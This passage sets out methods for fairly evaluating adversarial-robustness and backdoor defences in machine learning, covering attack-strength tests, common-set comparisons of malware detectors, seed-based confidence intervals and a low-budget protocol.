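Write $Y$ for a model's true robust accuracy and $\hat Y=Y+e$ for the measured one, where $e$ is the amount by which an imperfect attack overstates it. Leaving sampling error aside, the measured gain of a new defence is

$$\hat Y_{\text{new}}-\hat Y_{\text{base}}=(Y_{\text{new}}-Y_{\text{base}})+(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{base}})$$

If an attack overstates the new defence's robust accuracy by 12 points and the baseline's by 2, the new defence's measured advantage is 10 points too large. Running the same attack on both models doesn't make the two errors equal. Each model, including the baselines, therefore needs to be tested with an attack adapted to it. It also needs to be tested with attacks not used in its training, because it may have overfitted to its training attack.

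The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues has several items that help show whether an attack is working. The most relevant to a comparison of defences are:

- Double the number of attack steps. The success rate should not rise.
- Increase the perturbation budget. The success rate should never fall, and with no limit it should reach 100%.
- Try an attack that doesn't use gradients. It should do worse than the gradient-based ones.
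- Try inputs altered to fool other models. The undefended baseline and an adversarially trained model are both good sources of these.
- Remove the protective components and attack what is left. If the model still seems robust, something else is probably obstructing the attack.

If a defence includes adversarial training, the developer has to remove that training as well for the last check. Otherwise, the training would keep the network genuinely robust.

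Carlini and colleagues describe the list as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and tell readers not to follow it mindlessly. A useless defence could meet every item, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not meet every item. A paper should report the checks that apply to its models and explain why it left out the others.

### Testing whether the attack is strong enough

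When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to check for a weak attack by planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the attack finds one:

1. Take a test image and create random altered versions of it, many of them well inside the perturbation budget and at least one at its edge.
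2. Keep the defended network as it is, except for its final layer.
3. Train a new final layer with two labels. It should give one label to the original image and the versions well inside the budget, and the other label to those at the edge. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the paper's own attack on this modified network. A version at the edge has a different label and is within the budget, so the attack has at least one solution.
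5. Repeat this for many images and record how often the attack succeeds.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds at least 95% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, because the test means little if random changes work nearly as often. Adding more inner versions makes the test harder. The researchers advise starting with the hardest setting and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't get a near-perfect score at any setting, it fails the test.

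The test flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations of published defences. In one of these, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time even though a solution always existed. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%.

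One of the two flawed evaluations that passed the test used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. The attack moved images away from those labels, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy.

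For systems with an adversarial-example detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example must get past the detector. In the second, the detector must flag the planted example, and the attack has to find an example that gets flagged. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The original attack on one such system scored 26% and 63% on the two versions, and a better attack then reduced the system's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

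Passing the test is necessary but doesn't prove that an attack is strong. All 13 original evaluations were weak, so they can't show how often the test would flag a sound evaluation. The test is designed for networks with a linear final layer, so researchers would have to devise another version for a random forest.

Zimmermann and colleagues propose the test for new defences. We infer from the formula above that it should be applied to the baselines too, because a weak attack on a baseline hides part of the new defence's gain.

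### Comparing detectors on the same files

Comparing detectors by attack success rate can mislead even when every attack is strong, because researchers usually attack only the malicious files that each detector caught beforehand, and those files differ between detectors. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, solve this by attacking only the files that all the detectors catch.

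Let $D_m$ be the set of malicious files that detector $m$ catches before the attack, and $E_m$ the set that evade it afterwards. The usual success rate and the one on the common files are

$$\text{ASR}_m=\frac{|D_m\cap E_m|}{|D_m|},\qquad \text{ASR}^{C}_m=\frac{|C\cap E_m|}{|C|},\qquad C=\bigcap_k D_k$$

In an invented example, detector A catches 90 of 100 malicious files. Detector B catches only the 50 easiest, all of which A catches too:

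| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, evade after the attack | 30 | 10 |
| Usual attack success rate | 33.3% | 20% |
| Evasions among the 50 common files | 5 | 10 |
| Success rate on the common files | 10% | 20% |
| Still caught after the attack, out of all 100 | 60 | 40 |

B has the lower success rate by the usual measure, but only because it missed the 40 harder files that A caught. On the files that both caught, A does better.

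Restricting the comparison to the common set introduces its own bias. Twenty-five of A's 30 losses were among the harder files, which the common set leaves out, so the 10% success rate greatly understates how often an attacker can evade A. The result also depends on which other detectors are in the study. If a third detector caught only 20 of the 50 files, and the attack failed against both A and B on all 20, the success rate against each would drop to zero even though neither detector had changed.

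A fair protocol could also report the last row of the table, which uses the same denominator for every detector and counts files missed before the attack as failures. This suggestion is inferred, and it needs no new experiments if the attack has already been run on every file that each detector catches.

Li and colleagues applied the method to AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts to changing malware by learning from older files and 500 recent ones. It turns each file into an image and learns similar internal features for old and new files. They compared nine models over five months in 2024, at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. One model was undefended, six were trained against PGD, and two were trained against MalGuise, an attack that rewrites parts of a program without changing what it does.

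The table gives average results for five of them. The success rates use only the common files:

| Model | PGD at 8/255 | MalGuise | Malware caught without an attack | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended AdvDA | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Trained against PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Trained against PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Trained against MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
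| Trained against MalGuise, old and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection from the other, which is a strong reason to test with attacks left out of training. The budget also mattered, since the model trained at 2/255 let through 3.2% of files at that budget but 75.9% at 8/255.

MalGuise has the lowest success rate against the last model, but that model catches fewer than half as many malicious files as undefended AdvDA. If the success rates applied to every file the models catch, the last model would catch about 30% of malware under attack and undefended AdvDA about 61%. The success rates are probably higher outside the common set, but undefended AdvDA would have to lose more than half of its detections to do as badly. Li and colleagues report both measures and recommend training on recent files only.

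The weakest detector also largely determines which files are in the common set. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the September set held 54 of the dataset's 1,337 malicious files from that month, so a single file changes the success rate by almost two percentage points.

The selection may also help explain why MalGuise did so poorly against undefended AdvDA. Li and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. They confirmed that the attack works by testing it on another detector, MalConv, where it succeeded with over 90% of the common files. But those files were selected because the nine AdvDA models detected them with confidence, regardless of MalConv's results, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of the selection.

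### Repeated runs and intervals

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so a paper should train each model with several random seeds. When two models share a seed and a test set, the best summary is the difference between them for each seed. With $n$ seeds, mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, a 95% interval for the gain is

$$\bar d\ \pm\ t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

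where $t_{n-1}$ is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five. Suppose that five seeds give gains of 2.1, 0.4, 1.6, 2.5 and 0.9 points. The interval runs from 0.4 to 2.6, so the method probably helps. With only the first three seeds it would run from −0.8 to 3.5, and the method might do nothing.

Ghamizi and colleagues think repeating whole experiments is unnecessary in deep learning, because training already involves many batches and epochs. They ran their experiments five times and found a standard deviation below 1%, which is small enough for single runs to show the differences of 10 points or more in their study. But if two models each have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is as large as many gains over a good adversarially trained baseline.

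Abad and colleagues recommend repeated runs. They ran backdoor defences ten times with one network and one attack. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

Papers that compare many methods also need to allow for chance findings. *TARE* (2026) does this for the cost of backdoor defences, measured on models with a backdoor and on matching models that never had one. For one attack, the two measures ranked seven of 28 pairs of defences in opposite orders, and four of these reversals remained significant after correction for the number of pairs tested. The paper counts two other sets of experiments as failed tests of the same claim. It also reports that one reversal was significant across all eleven seeds, but not across only the eight that came after the researchers had fixed their plan.

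The plus-or-minus figures in a paper don't always measure training randomness. In Li and colleagues' study, they measure variation between months, which also reflects changes in the malware.

### How widely practice varies

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025 at leading AI and security conferences or widely used as baselines. Backdoors are a different threat from evasion, so the counts say nothing directly about adversarially trained baselines. They do show how far evaluations can differ within one field:

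| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Release source code | about 80% |
| Test on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Consider an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Report clean accuracy | about 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Test on ImageNet | about 20% |
| Report running time | about 5% |

The figure for adaptive attackers is uncertain, because Abad and colleagues write elsewhere that researchers almost never test against them. Most papers compared their defence with five or six others, but the newest of the five most common baselines dates from 2021. A few papers had no baseline defence.

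The choice of dataset can reverse a ranking. When Abad and colleagues tested about 15 defences, NAD and PDB were among the best on CIFAR-100, but both failed on ImageNet. Only Metasift kept accuracy high on ImageNet (roughly 66% to 80%) while stopping nearly all attacks, yet its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 12%.

Some of these failures may be due to poor settings. Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings, which they consider the only fair option, but they accept that this probably underestimated several defences. Their experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, and tuning the defences would have taken far more.

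### A minimum version for a small budget

A group with little computing power can still support a narrow claim that a component adds robustness. This reduced version is inferred from the steps above:

1. Choose one dataset and one small architecture. Adversarially train it with and without the component, and add an undefended model.
2. Give each adversarially trained model five tuning trials, scored on attacked validation examples.
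3. Train the final models with three seeds. Report every run and the interval for the difference.
4. Attack both adversarially trained models with a standard set of attacks and with one adapted to each. Run Zimmermann and colleagues' test on a few hundred images.
5. Quote the published result of the most robust model for the same data and threat model, so that readers can see how far behind the small models are.

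If an ordinary training run takes one unit of compute, a run with a ten-step inner attack takes about eleven. The two adversarially trained models then need 176 units, and three undefended runs bring the total to 179. A fuller study that gave the same pair and three competitors 20 trials and five final runs each would need 1,375 units for those five models alone.

Training with a one-step attack would reduce the 179 units to about 35. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares the robustness and compute use of over twenty fast adversarial training methods in one codebase, which should help the group choose one. One-step training can leave a network with no resistance to stronger attacks, so the group should test the baseline against PGD before using it.

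When a study lacks the resources to treat all methods equally, it should favour the baselines. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast method, reports a single run on ImageNet-100 and uses three seeds elsewhere. On ImageNet-100, it did not tune the new method, but it used the baselines' settings from their original papers where these existed.

The minimum protocol can't show that the component would improve the best available system, help a larger network, or work on other data. It leaves out the model that has the component but no adversarial training, so it can't show whether the component and adversarial training fix the same weaknesses. With three seeds, a real gain of one or two points may be impossible to tell from chance. If the group used one-step adversarial training, its result applies only to models trained that way, and the gain could disappear with a full PGD baseline.
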